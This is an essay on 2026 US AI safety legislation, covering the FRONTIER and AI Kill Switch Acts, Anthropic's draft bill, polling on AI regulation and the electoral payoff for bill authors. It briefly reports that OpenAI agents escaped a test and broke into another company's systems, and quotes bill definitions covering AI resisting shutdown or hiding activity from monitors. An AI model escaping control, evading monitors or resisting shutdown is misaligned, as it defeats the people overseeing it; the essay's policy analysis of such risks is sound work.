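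The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the secretary would need a new finding to renew it. The government would have to show that a catastrophe was imminent to stop a release, whereas under the Center for AI Policy's model law an unconvincing audit was enough to hold a system back.

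Trahan's office says the preemption clause targets the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The states would trade their own rules for federal ones that are tougher in some ways. The maximum penalty for most violations would be $1 million a day, while California's is $1 million in total per violation. State attorneys general could also choose to receive companies' reports and to sue under the federal law. But a state that thought the federal audits were weak could no longer demand better ones. The June draft would have lifted its override after three years, but the summary of the July bill includes no such limit.

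### A shutdown bill with advocates behind it

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The advocates are much easier to see here. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, includes statements of support from the AI Policy Network, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ControlAI, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Future of Life Institute. It also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute, whose founder also set up the AI Policy Network.

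The groups gave different reasons for supporting the bill. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argued that companies able to control their systems would release them faster and win more customers. Connor Leahy of ControlAI said that superintelligence could cause human extinction, and that the bill was a step in the right direction but did not solve that problem. A Republican worried about competitiveness and a Democrat worried about catastrophe can therefore each use one of these arguments. The statements show that the groups endorsed the bill, but not that any of them wrote it.

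The U.S. House of Representatives' text of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, from companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to keep the ability to stop a system, cut off its users or shut it down, and would have 15 days to report an incident. The secretary of homeland security could then order a response in proportion to the danger, and a company that disobeyed could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could go to court, but asking for reconsideration wouldn't suspend the order.

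Lieu's office describes this as a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The text is narrower because the secretary must first determine that an incident has occurred. An incident doesn't have to hurt anyone, though. A system only has to resist a lawful shutdown, hide what it is doing from its monitors, or pursue a goal its developer didn't intend.

The definitions also exclude anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". But OpenAI's agents, which Lieu cites as a reason for the bill, escaped from a test. A company in OpenAI's position could argue that the exclusion covers it, and the government would have to argue that the test ended when the system escaped. Advocates who review draft bills professionally are well placed to suggest a sentence that could settle the question.

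The House's copy of the text is dated 13 July, the week before OpenAI disclosed the escape. Lieu therefore had a bill almost ready when the accident gave reporters and colleagues a reason to care about it, much as Kingdon's account of policy windows would predict.

Congress couldn't pass both House bills as they stand. The FRONTIER Act makes the commerce secretary's orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, while Lieu and Moran's Kill Switch Act gives emergency powers to homeland security. Congress could probably reconcile them, since the FRONTIER Act covers predicted harm and the Kill Switch Act applies once an incident has happened, but someone would have to decide which department takes charge when an incident suggests that a worse one will follow.

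### The Senate talks

The most powerful negotiators were in the Senate. The Reuters article *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reported on 11 September that the Republican majority leader, John Thune, was discussing a bill with Ted Cruz, who chaired the commerce committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The bill would give AI developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Wiener had put a similar duty in SB 1047.

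Four days later, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) added that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof of reasonable precautions and send in government auditors. The negotiators also wanted to let the government block unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court, and to stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks. These details came from unnamed aides and lobbyists describing a text that was still changing, so they are a poor guide to what the senators would have agreed to.

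Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that senators might introduce the bill in mid-September. By the end of the month the talks had stalled, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, then published her own framework. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* says she wants federal safety standards and independent audits before a company releases a covered model. In late November, Cruz told reporters he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

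### Anthropic's draft

Companies can supply bill text too. On 16 October, Politico reported that Anthropic's representatives had privately offered members of Congress a draft bill, and Reuters relayed the details in *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Under the draft, blocking a model would require a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. These thresholds are close to those in the FRONTIER Act, which also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight.

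The procedure differs more than the thresholds. Independent evaluators would examine a company's models periodically and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the commerce department. The company could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. If the department agreed that the risk was serious, it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the secretary gives the order and the company contests it afterwards. The hours spent persuading a judge could matter a great deal if the model is already spreading between computers.

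Anthropic has understandable reasons to want a judge involved. In 2026 the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon, then forced it to suspend its most advanced models for almost three weeks. It might well fear that a secretary would use emergency powers to punish it. The draft would also forbid every other federal department and official from suspending a model, which would protect Anthropic from another such suspension. The public shares this interest, because a government that can shut down a company's main product at will can also extract favours from it. But Anthropic is asking for protection from orders it would have to obey itself.

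The draft would override certain state laws, including some in California, where Anthropic had supported SB 53. In June the company had written that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". Anthropic can argue that its own draft is such a law, but that depends on how strong the draft is. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, considers it "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. He also called it "pretty reasonable" and said Anthropic had done more than other frontier companies.

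Anthropic defended the draft by saying that it put into legal form the proposals in the company's "Advanced AI Framework", published earlier in the year. A spokesperson said the bill would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments" and would make testing, disclosure and independent evaluation compulsory. If the draft does follow the framework, the company didn't hide its general position. Legislators still need the draft's text to judge it, because they can't tell from a framework that lets the government block models that a judge must approve each use of that power.

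An office that received this draft would do well to ask a safety group to mark it up, and then ask Anthropic to mark up the group's version.

### What support from both parties has bought

Any member can introduce a bill alone, so neither the FRONTIER Act nor the AI Kill Switch Act needed sponsors from both parties to be introduced. The House then referred the FRONTIER Act to its energy and science committees. The bill's page on the legislative tracker LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), showed no further action by early September. The number of cosponsors rose from five to 11 by mid-November, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's survey *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Including Obernolte, that makes 12 of the House's 435 members.

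The Kill Switch Act was also still in committee in late August, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*. That month, Lieu said in an interview that Congress needed to pass it within the year, as his office relayed in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). By November, Crowell & Moring listed it among the bills that members planned to push in the next Congress. Hawley and Blumenthal had no more success with their own AI bill, although *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported in September that they were pressing congressional leaders for a vote.

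In the same months, Congress showed how quickly it can pass a bipartisan bill. Two Republican and two Democratic senators wrote the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which speeds up permits for energy projects and data centres on federal land, and introduced it in September. KUNC's *Bipartisan BAAJA energy bill passes; heads to Trump's desk* (2026) reports that it passed the Senate by 62 to 33 on 20 November and the House by 249 to 176 on 1 December. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Chairman Guthrie Celebrates the Signing of Bipartisan Permitting Reform* (2026) reports that President Trump signed it two days later.

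That bill needed votes from both parties. Fifteen of its 62 Senate votes came from Democrats and an independent, and without them it would have fallen well short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster. But the president also called it a "BIG WIN", and the Republican majority had wanted easier permits throughout that Congress. The AI safety bills had neither kind of support. Trump said in September that the government already had the powers it needed over AI companies, which Reuters took as a sign that he wouldn't sign new rules. This is only one energy bill, but it suggests that a sponsor from each party helps most when the people who control the agenda already want the bill.

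Obernolte and Peters both praised the FRONTIER Act for avoiding a patchwork of state rules, and preempting those rules was probably necessary to keep the Republican sponsors. But preemption also lost the bill some Democratic support, a year after the Senate had almost unanimously dropped a ban on state AI laws. Suhas Subramanyam, one of the Democratic sponsors, called the bill imperfect but said Congress needed something that could pass and become law that year. The bill had not passed by early December.

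All the bills will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Their sponsors will have to reintroduce them, but the text and the sponsors' agreement can carry over. A bill with sponsors from both parties may also survive a change of majority better than a partisan one. The Center for AI Policy had to rewrite its model law to suit Republicans and would now have been rewriting it again for Democrats.

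The new majority improves the prospects for audits. Cantwell, who led the Senate commerce committee until 2025, could return as its chair with a framework that already calls for them. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants audits for every frontier developer, told the Associated Press that she saw "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress. But the AP found no consensus on which core ideas would go into a final bill.

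Advocates will also have an ally in Scott Wiener, who carried SB 1047 and SB 53 in California and won a seat in the House in November. Crowell & Moring report that he wants federal safety standards with independent verification, fines for companies that violate them, and protection for whistleblowers.

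## Do polls change what legislators do?

When Ted Lieu's office announced the AI Kill Switch Act, it cited a poll by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) as well as the groups that endorsed the bill. An advocate may use a poll to show a legislator that a position is safe because few voters would object to it, and a national survey can support that claim. She may want to show that voters in his own district favour the position, which takes a decent sample from the district. To show that some of them care enough to vote for him because of it, she needs evidence of how much AI matters to them compared with other issues.

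García Martínez brings polls to ControlAI's briefings because parliamentarians have many issues to choose from and are more likely to engage with one that matters to their constituents. She says parliamentarians have generally received her figures well, though "some policymakers are more poll-sensitive than others". In California, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told KQED in August 2024 that protection from AI's risks was "polling at astronomical rates" and that legislators were going to provide it. She already favoured regulation, so the polls may have helped her argue for it more than they persuaded her.

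Some groups do more of the work that a legislator's staff would otherwise do. Center for Humane Technology's *AI Legislative Guide* covers five AI issues. For each, it gives legislators a finding about public opinion, suggested talking points and a list of policies.

### What AIPI and ControlAI asked

AIPI said in a September 2024 press release, *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, that it would use its polls to build relationships with lawmakers as an expert on AI policy and to "pressure lawmakers to take action".

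In January 2026 AIPI surveyed 2,830 likely voters online in ten House districts that either party could win. AIPI's *Generic Toplines* (2026) gives the exact questions. In one, voters chose between two approaches. Under "no regulation", AI systems would face no requirements, and their users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity. Under "regulatory guardrails", companies would have to build safety measures into their most advanced models, including measures to stop people using AI to create bioweapons and to stop AI evading human control. Voters preferred guardrails by 81% to 8%, and Republicans did by 78% to 10%. AIPI's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* reports this result and a similar one, 81% to 6%, from 3,969 voters in eight states with competitive Senate races.

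That was an easy choice, because AIPI listed the dangers that guardrails would prevent and none of their drawbacks. A harder question in the same survey got nearly the same answer. AIPI described a bill that would require safety tests before release, and included the opponents' argument that it would slow innovation and give the government too much control. Voters still supported the bill by 76% to 10%. They were much less sure about giving the government's AI testing centre a permanent legal basis, which 49% supported and 23% opposed.

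The same respondents also considered a ban on building more powerful AI systems until research showed that they would be safe.

| Choice AIPI offered | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation or guardrails | 8% | 81% | 11% |
| No regulation or a ban | 20% | 62% | 18% |
| A ban or guardrails | 22% | 64% | 14% |

Voters prefer a ban to no regulation by three to one, but they prefer guardrails to a ban by almost three to one. A group that wants a ban and a group that wants audits could therefore each truthfully cite a figure that supports its position. A legislator should ask what the alternative was before relying on either figure.

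YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for ControlAI on 16 and 17 January 2025. According to ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025), 87% supported a safety regime for AI development, 74% wanted to make the government's AI Safety Institute a regulator, and 60% would prohibit AI that is smarter than humans. The summary omits the full questions, so readers can't tell from it whether respondents heard any argument against a prohibition or any milder alternative. If British voters resemble the American ones, many of the 60% would choose guardrails if YouGov offered that option.

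ControlAI released the poll with the statement that its briefings promote, which then had 16 signatories (Perrigo, 2025, *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does*, *TIME*). Opinion on superintelligence may have been fairly stable by then. In an earlier YouGov survey, 60% also wanted public policy to prevent it, though the two questions may have differed (ControlAI, 2023, *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation*).

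### How precise a poll is

For a random sample of n people, the usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who give a particular answer. The margin is widest when opinion is evenly divided, at 3.1 percentage points for 1,000 respondents and 4.9 points for 400. Because n is under the square root, a pollster has to quadruple the sample to halve the margin.

Pollsters weight their samples, counting some respondents more heavily than others to match the electorate, which widens the margin of error. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, reports a margin of 4.2 points, about what a simple random sample of 540 people would give. AIPI also recruits from online panels, whose members may differ from other voters in ways that weighting doesn't correct.

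The problem is much worse for a legislator who wants to know about his own district. A national sample of 1,000, spread evenly over the 435 House districts, would include two or three of his constituents. AIPI did better in January by concentrating on ten districts. AIPI's *Generic Crosstabs* (2026) lists between 248 and 300 respondents in each, for a margin of error of about 6 points before weighting and 7 or 8 after. The estimates are less precise for a Republican member who cares most about his own party's voters. In Michigan's seventh district, AIPI reached only 61 Republicans, for a margin of more than 12 points before weighting.

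A lopsided result can be informative despite a district poll's margin of error. If 81% of a district sample chose guardrails and the true figure were 73%, the member would still know that most of his voters favored them. But a closer result may not show which side has the majority. AIPI asked whether states should be able to regulate AI even if the federal government also does, or whether federal law should override state law. Across the ten districts, 49% chose state regulation and 37% chose federal override. If a single district split the same way, the 12-point lead would have a margin of error of about 14 points after weighting, so the member couldn't tell from the poll which side his voters were on.

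Advocates have also used district polls most pointedly on preemption. On 4 June 2026, the day Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released their draft bill, The Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) announced survey results from both members' districts. Trahan later proposed, without Obernolte's support, to let stronger state laws stand. The results were similarly unfavorable to both members, so the difference between them probably has more to do with their parties than with the polls.

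### How wording changed the majority on SB 1047

In 2024, supporters and opponents of SB 1047, Scott Wiener's first AI safety bill in California, published polls with opposite majorities. AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) had supporters ahead by 39 points. A month later, a poll commissioned by the California Chamber of Commerce had opponents ahead by 18 points. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) gives that poll's results and full wording. Sampling error can't explain the difference between the two polls. In September, AIPI ran another poll with Dean Ball, a Mercatus Center researcher who was sceptical of regulating AI. They wrote the questions together after critics had objected to AIPI's earlier polls.

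| | Chamber of Commerce | AIPI alone | AIPI with Ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date in 2024 | 9–12 August | 9 July | 13–14 September |
| Sample | 1,005 likely voters | 1,000 Californians | 1,018 likely voters |
| Description of the bill | A new agency "to determine how AI models can be developed", and fines for "small startup companies" | Safety tests, and liability for catastrophic harm if a developer took too few precautions | Safety protocols, audits, certification, a new state board and lawsuits by the attorney general |
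| Argument for it | None | AI could aid cyberattacks and the development of biological weapons | The same dangers |
| Argument against it | Companies would take investment and jobs elsewhere | Red tape would harm innovation, drive companies away and hurt small developers | It would concentrate power in the industry and harm open-source AI |
| Support | 28% | 59% | 62% |
| Oppose | 46% | 20% | 25% |

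The Chamber's question about SB 1047 did not mention safety. Just before asking it, the pollster primed respondents by telling them that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in California within five years (the state has fewer than 20 million workers) and asking how important it was for California to lead the industry.

The Chamber told The American Prospect that the wording came directly from the bill. The size of the fines was defensible, since a penalty of 10% of a model's training cost could reach tens of millions of dollars. But the bill's $100 million threshold would have exempted nearly every small start-up. Wiener said the question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring".

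AIPI's July question was much fairer, since it gave both sides' arguments, but it wasn't neutral. It left out the new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, which the Chamber's pollster mentioned first. When AIPI asked about eight parts of the bill separately, the agency was the least popular, with 53% in favour, compared with 74% for safety measures. Each side therefore described the parts of the bill that most helped its case.

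The joint poll is the best of the three because a sceptic accepted its wording. It described the new board and the attorney general's powers, and 62% still supported the bill. This suggests that AIPI's earlier majority was real and that the Chamber's depended on its wording. Other polls by supporters had found higher support. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor of the bill, reported 77% in May. AIPI's *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes* reported 65%, and another AIPI poll in late August found 70%.

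But support in the joint poll was weaker on later questions. Voters agreed with the supporters' arguments over the opponents' by 54% to 28%. When they also learned who was on each side, including the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton in favour and Nancy Pelosi against, the margin narrowed to 48% to 33%. The supporters' lead had fallen to 15 points, from 37 earlier in the questionnaire. The questions weren't identical, so the drop doesn't measure persuasion exactly, but a legislator would be right to wonder how much of the initial support would remain after a well-funded opposition campaign.

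Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill two weeks later. In AIPI's July poll, 52% wanted him to sign it and 14% wanted a veto.

### Support without salience

Surveys by organisations outside the AI safety movement also find that people want rules for AI. In a Pew Research Center survey reported by KQED in 2024, 67% of Americans familiar with chatbots worried more about regulation not going far enough than about it going too far. In Britain, NatCen, a social research organisation, found in 2024–25 that 72% of adults supported laws regulating AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute found 89% support for an independent regulator with enforcement powers, according to TechRound. That is higher than the 74% support ControlAI found for turning the AI Safety Institute into one.

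ControlAI's figures therefore don't look inflated, at least on the general idea of regulation, but the comparison is weak evidence of support for particular bills. *What does the public think about AI*, a review by the research institute GovAI, points out that AI is a varied and shifting concept and that attitudes to it have several sides. People who tell NatCen they want AI laws may be thinking about facial recognition or welfare decisions, which it asked about, rather than frontier models. A politician can safely conclude that voters want some regulation, but not that they want independent audits of companies above a certain revenue.

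He also has to consider salience, or how much an issue matters to voters compared with other issues. Someone can strongly favour safety tests and never think about them when choosing a candidate. In February, Navigator Research (2026) gave 1,500 likely voters in competitive House districts a list of 16 issues. Threats to democracy came first at 23%, followed by government corruption at 18% and inflation at 14%. AI wasn't on the list, so the survey doesn't show whether respondents cared about it, but the omission suggests that Navigator didn't expect AI to decide many votes in the year's closest races. The survey came five months before OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, an incident that may have changed voters' priorities.

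In its July 2024 survey, AIPI asked about salience more directly. 38% of Californians said they would be more likely to vote for their state representative if that person supported SB 1047, 16% said they would be more likely to vote against them, and 47% said it would make no difference. The 38% is probably too high, because the pollster had just asked a dozen questions about the bill, and voters in a real election have many other things to weigh. In September 2024, AIPI acknowledged that AI was less salient than other topics.

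When voters pay little attention to an issue, politicians can safely support or abandon a popular bill. Newsom could veto SB 1047 against the wishes of most Californians partly because few of them were likely to hold it against him. The companies that opposed the bill cared much more about it than most voters did.

Some AI issues probably matter more to voters than others. The Center for Humane Technology's guide starts with data centres, and reports that 77% of Americans worry about their effect on electricity bills. It then covers jobs, legal responsibility for harm, children's safety and, last, powerful systems that the public can't oversee. The order may reflect the group's own priorities, but it would also suit advocates who want to start with something voters already worry about.

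### What legislators do with opinion data

A poll can correct a legislator only if he is wrong about his voters, and many are. The political scientists David Broockman and Christopher Skovron compared politicians' beliefs about their constituents' views with survey estimates of those views, relying mainly on data from 1,858 state legislators and candidates in 2014. Politicians in both parties considerably overestimated how conservative their constituents were, Republicans more so than Democrats. If the same is true of AI, a Republican legislator may well think his voters oppose regulation when most of them favour it.

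Political insiders make similar mistakes. Alexander Furnas found that unelected officials, lobbyists and journalists all overestimate how much the public agrees with them, according to a podcast introduction by the Niskanen Center, a think tank. A staffer who thinks AI catastrophe is science fiction probably believes most voters agree. Advocates who worry about extinction could presumably overestimate how many voters share their fear, so they have good reason to run polls even if no legislator reads the results.

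Whether legislators act on better information is a separate question, and two sets of field experiments point in opposite directions.

*Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (Butler and Nickerson, 2011) reports an experiment conducted during a special session of New Mexico's legislature in the summer of 2008. Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 residents about the governor's spending proposals and sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were "much more likely" than the others to vote in line with their constituents' opinion. They concluded that legislators want to be more responsive than they usually manage to be.

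This is unusually good evidence, because the researchers chose the recipients at random and measured votes instead of stated intentions. New Mexico is also small enough for useful district polls, and the survey averaged about 150 respondents in each of its 70 House districts. But the legislature has only 112 members, and at most 56 can have received the results. In a simple comparison of two groups that size, gaps of up to about 18 points can arise by chance. The study could therefore detect only a large effect, and when a small study finds one, the true effect is often smaller.

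Legislators who received the results might have told colleagues who did not, which would make the two groups more alike and hide part of the effect. The experiment was too small to detect such sharing, according to a corrected analysis (Coppock 2016). *Information Spillovers* (Coppock 2015) had reported evidence of sharing and estimated that the total effect was twice the original figure, but the correction traced that estimate to a coding error.

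The second study was much larger and far more discouraging. For *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, Kalla and Porter (2020) invited 2,346 legislators to view an online dashboard of their constituents' opinions, based on a large 2016 academic survey. Despite extensive efforts to reach them, only 11% opened it in the first experiment and 2.3% in the second. Those who did were no more accurate about their constituents' views afterwards.

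Kalla's 2018 dissertation, *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites*, concluded that most state legislators don't care about learning public opinion. That conclusion is stronger than the results require. A legislator may ignore an invitation to a website because he is busy or gets dozens like it, and still pay attention to a single page about a bill he has to vote on tomorrow. The finding about accuracy is more worrying, since it concerns people who did look. But that group was fairly small, since 11% would be only about 260 people even if all 2,346 had been in the first experiment.

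### Which experiment AI resembles

The studies differ in ways that could explain their results. The New Mexico researchers sent legislators the figures directly, while Kalla and Porter's legislators had to look them up. The New Mexico figures concerned proposals that legislators were about to decide on in a short session, while the dashboard covered well-known policies on which most had probably long since taken positions. The studies also measured different outcomes, and a legislator can change one vote after reading a letter without revising his general picture of the district. Adam Thal's work, also described by the Niskanen Center, fits this. He found that politicians overestimated how much their constituents struggled financially, and that correcting them didn't change their opinions. The New Mexico result may also be partly due to luck.

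Many legislators have no settled position on AI, just as many had none on the New Mexico proposals. Under the persuasion theory of lobbying, news about voters should move these legislators most. A state legislator who receives a credible poll of his own district a week before voting on an AI bill is in much the same position as Butler and Nickerson's subjects.

Most AI polls reach legislators in different circumstances. They usually cover a country, a state or a group of districts, and Congress seldom has a vote coming, because the main AI safety bills of 2026 never reached the floor. A staffer who receives such a poll is more like the legislators who never opened the dashboard.

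Who sends the poll also matters. Butler and Nickerson sent each legislator the district's results, whatever they were. An advocacy group doesn't have to do that, and a legislator should learn less from each of a group's polls if the group shares only those that favour its cause. Anyone in Sacramento who saw both the Chamber's and AIPI's figures in August 2024 had good reason to distrust polls from either side.

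Writing the questions with an opponent, as AIPI did with Ball, partly solves this. But they ran the poll two weeks after the legislature passed SB 1047, when the governor was the only politician who could still use the results.

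## What does giving officials the credit gain, and what does it cost?

A good poll can persuade a legislator that a bill is safe to support. Sponsoring the bill still takes months of her staff's time, and she will want something in return. Advocates without money or voters behind them can offer her little besides credit for the bill.

In *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974), the political scientist David Mayhew explained why members of Congress want credit. He assumed that they care only about re-election, and therefore expected them to spend much of their time claiming credit. To get it, they must persuade voters that they were personally responsible, which is hard for a national law because Congress has 535 voting members. Mayhew therefore expected members to prefer benefits that go to one person, group or place at a time and that they visibly helped deliver, such as a new bridge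 or a constituent's delayed pension.

Legislators can't easily claim credit for an AI safety law, because it protects everyone a little and, if it works, the harm it was meant to prevent doesn't happen. A legislator's claim is more believable if reporters name him or her as the bill's sole author, and if the legislature is small (California's Senate has 40 members). An advocacy group would weaken that claim by telling the press that the bill was its own idea.

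Mayhew distinguished credit claiming from position taking, in which a member only has to say what voters want to hear. A member who introduces a bill can tell voters the next day that he has acted, even if no committee ever considers it. An advocate who wants a law therefore needs an author who would gain noticeably more from passing the bill than from introducing it. Such an author is probably easier to find in a state legislature than in Congress, where few bills pass.

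Voters seem to reward legislators for claiming credit. Justin Grimmer, Sean Westwood and Solomon Messing studied this in *The Impression of Influence* (2014), using a large collection of House members' press releases and experiments on how people respond to such messages. Claiming credit for local spending won legislators more support than other non-partisan messages did. People responded more to the number of claims than to the amount of money involved. Legislators also announced projects long before work began and implied that they deserved credit for spending they had done little to secure, mostly without losing support.

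This suggests that a legislator can gain from a bill somebody else wrote. But if voters barely notice the size of a grant, they are unlikely to notice that a law has lost its audits, and the legislator can claim credit for the weak version as easily as for the strong one. This extrapolates from spending to regulation, and the rewards for regulation may well be smaller. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for spending on disaster preparedness, which AI safety resembles more.

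### How advocates hand over the credit

The advocate supplies the clause, a short summary and a quotation. The office of the bill's author issues the announcement with the legislator's name in the headline and lists the advocate's group further down among the supporters. Ted Lieu's release on the AI Kill Switch Act followed this pattern and included statements from several groups. The FRONTIER Act release gave advocates even less credit, thanking "civil society advocates" without naming any.

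Some advocates also thank politicians publicly at election time. Public First is a non-profit founded by two former members of Congress, Republican Chris Stewart and Democrat Brad Carson. Carson also co-founded Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies Congress. Urwin reports in *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* that in February 2026 Public First was planning television advertisements "thanking" Senator Marsha Blackburn for her work on technology policy while she ran for governor of Tennessee. Free publicity from a lobbyist's ally comes close to what the exchange theory of lobbying describes, even if nobody mentions a bargain.

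When a bill needs both parties, each wants one of its own members to be seen leading it. A House bill formally has one sponsor, but offices share the credit by putting two names in the headline and publishing separately for their own audiences. Jay Obernolte's office announced the FRONTIER Act with his name first, while Lori Trahan's published its own summary. Few voters in California or Massachusetts see the other state's local news, so both members can tell their constituents that they led the effort.

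Credit is harder to share when the two sides want it for different things. Obernolte praised the bill for preventing a patchwork of state rules, but Trahan later proposed letting stronger state laws stand, so it is hard to write a joint announcement that suits both.

### Two authors run for Congress

Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, the legislators most closely identified with AI safety laws, both ran for the House in 2026. Both ran in safely Democratic districts, so their main opponents were other Democrats.

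Bores put AI safety at the centre of his campaign for New York's 12th district, and he could cite the RAISE Act as his record on the issue. According to Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*, his platform included independent testing of frontier models and a possible kill switch. He later added a tax on AI use and on equity in frontier companies, which would fund direct payments to compensate people for lost work.

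It also made Bores a target of Leading the Future, a super PAC funded largely by AI investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, which spent more than $8 million against him. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't give the money to candidates. Leading the Future's advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at the data company Palantir and for taking donations from its employees.

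Committees that favour AI safety spent more than $19 million supporting Bores. Over $13 million of that came from Jobs and Democracy PAC, part of the Public First network. Most of the rest came from a crypto executive's committee and one backed by AI workers and people with links to AI safety. Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher by 39% to 35%, with most of the votes counted. In his concession speech he called regulating AI "the fight of our time", according to Our Town Downtown's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I is "the Fight of Our Time"*.

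Wiener gave AI less prominence when he entered the race for Nancy Pelosi's San Francisco seat in October 2025. He said he had passed more than 100 laws, but the examples in CBS News' *San Francisco state Sen. Scott Wiener announces 2026 run* (2025) concern health insurance, housing, police masks and transit. They don't include SB 53, which Newsom had signed the month before. AI became more prominent later. Pho (2026) reports in *Scott Wiener and Connie Chan both want to rein in AI* that by September 2026 canvassers were preparing for harder questions after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning.

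In October, Public First Action, the network's non-profit, reportedly put another $3 million behind Wiener (Zhou, 2026, *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift*). His opponent, Connie Chan, conceded the day after the election. Wiener then led 55% to 44% with about 57% of the vote counted (KTVU, *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*). In his victory post, he promised to "rein in the threat of artificial intelligence", which he mentioned after the cost of living, the country's wars and the president's corruption (The Times of Israel, *Scott Wiener claims Pelosi's San Francisco seat in US midterms*).

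These results are weak evidence of whether voters reward a bill's author. Chan also wanted to rein in AI, so San Franciscans who cared about the issue had no opponent of regulation to vote against. Wiener had also been well ahead long before October, with a double-digit lead in the early count of the June primary, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In race for Pelosi's seat, her famed political influence was a factor* (2026). His win shows that carrying two AI safety bills didn't stop a strong candidate from winning in Anthropic's home city.

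Bores started as an underdog. Lasher, Governor Hochul's former policy director, was endorsed by both Hochul and the retiring member, and Michael Bloomberg spent at least $10 million supporting him. Bores's chances on the betting market Kalshi rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race to 31% on the eve of the vote, and his deficit in the polls shrank from nine points to four or less. The attacks may have raised his profile, or his allies' money may have outweighed them, but one race isn't enough evidence to tell which. Transformer concludes that AI was "not currently a winning issue", but Bores was an underdog who lost by four points, so AI may still have helped him.

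A legislator who takes the credit for a bill also takes the blame. The Secure AI Project worked with the RAISE Act's authors, but Bores was the only one Leading the Future could campaign against. The group apparently meant to warn other politicians, following the model of the crypto super PAC Fairshake, which spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024. If the warning works, legislators will decide not to introduce some bills, and that effect is hard to measure. An advocate who asks a legislator to take the lead ought to tell her that she might be targeted.

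### The committees' record in November

| | Leading the Future | Public First network |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races not yet called | 10 |

These totals come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a syndicated report published soon after the election. The success rates, 85% and 59%, don't measure influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. It also spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won Florida's governorship and publicly supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed.

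Both networks spent most heavily in the primaries. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) used federal records to show that they put $50.7 million into primaries, 42% of it into Bores's primary. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

The advertisements often had nothing to do with AI. Examples in the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) praise one member for standing up to drug companies and quote President Trump's endorsement of another. The committees evidently didn't expect many voters in those races to reward a candidate for her record on AI. A bill's author may therefore be rewarded less by voters than by a friendly committee that pays for advertisements about something else.

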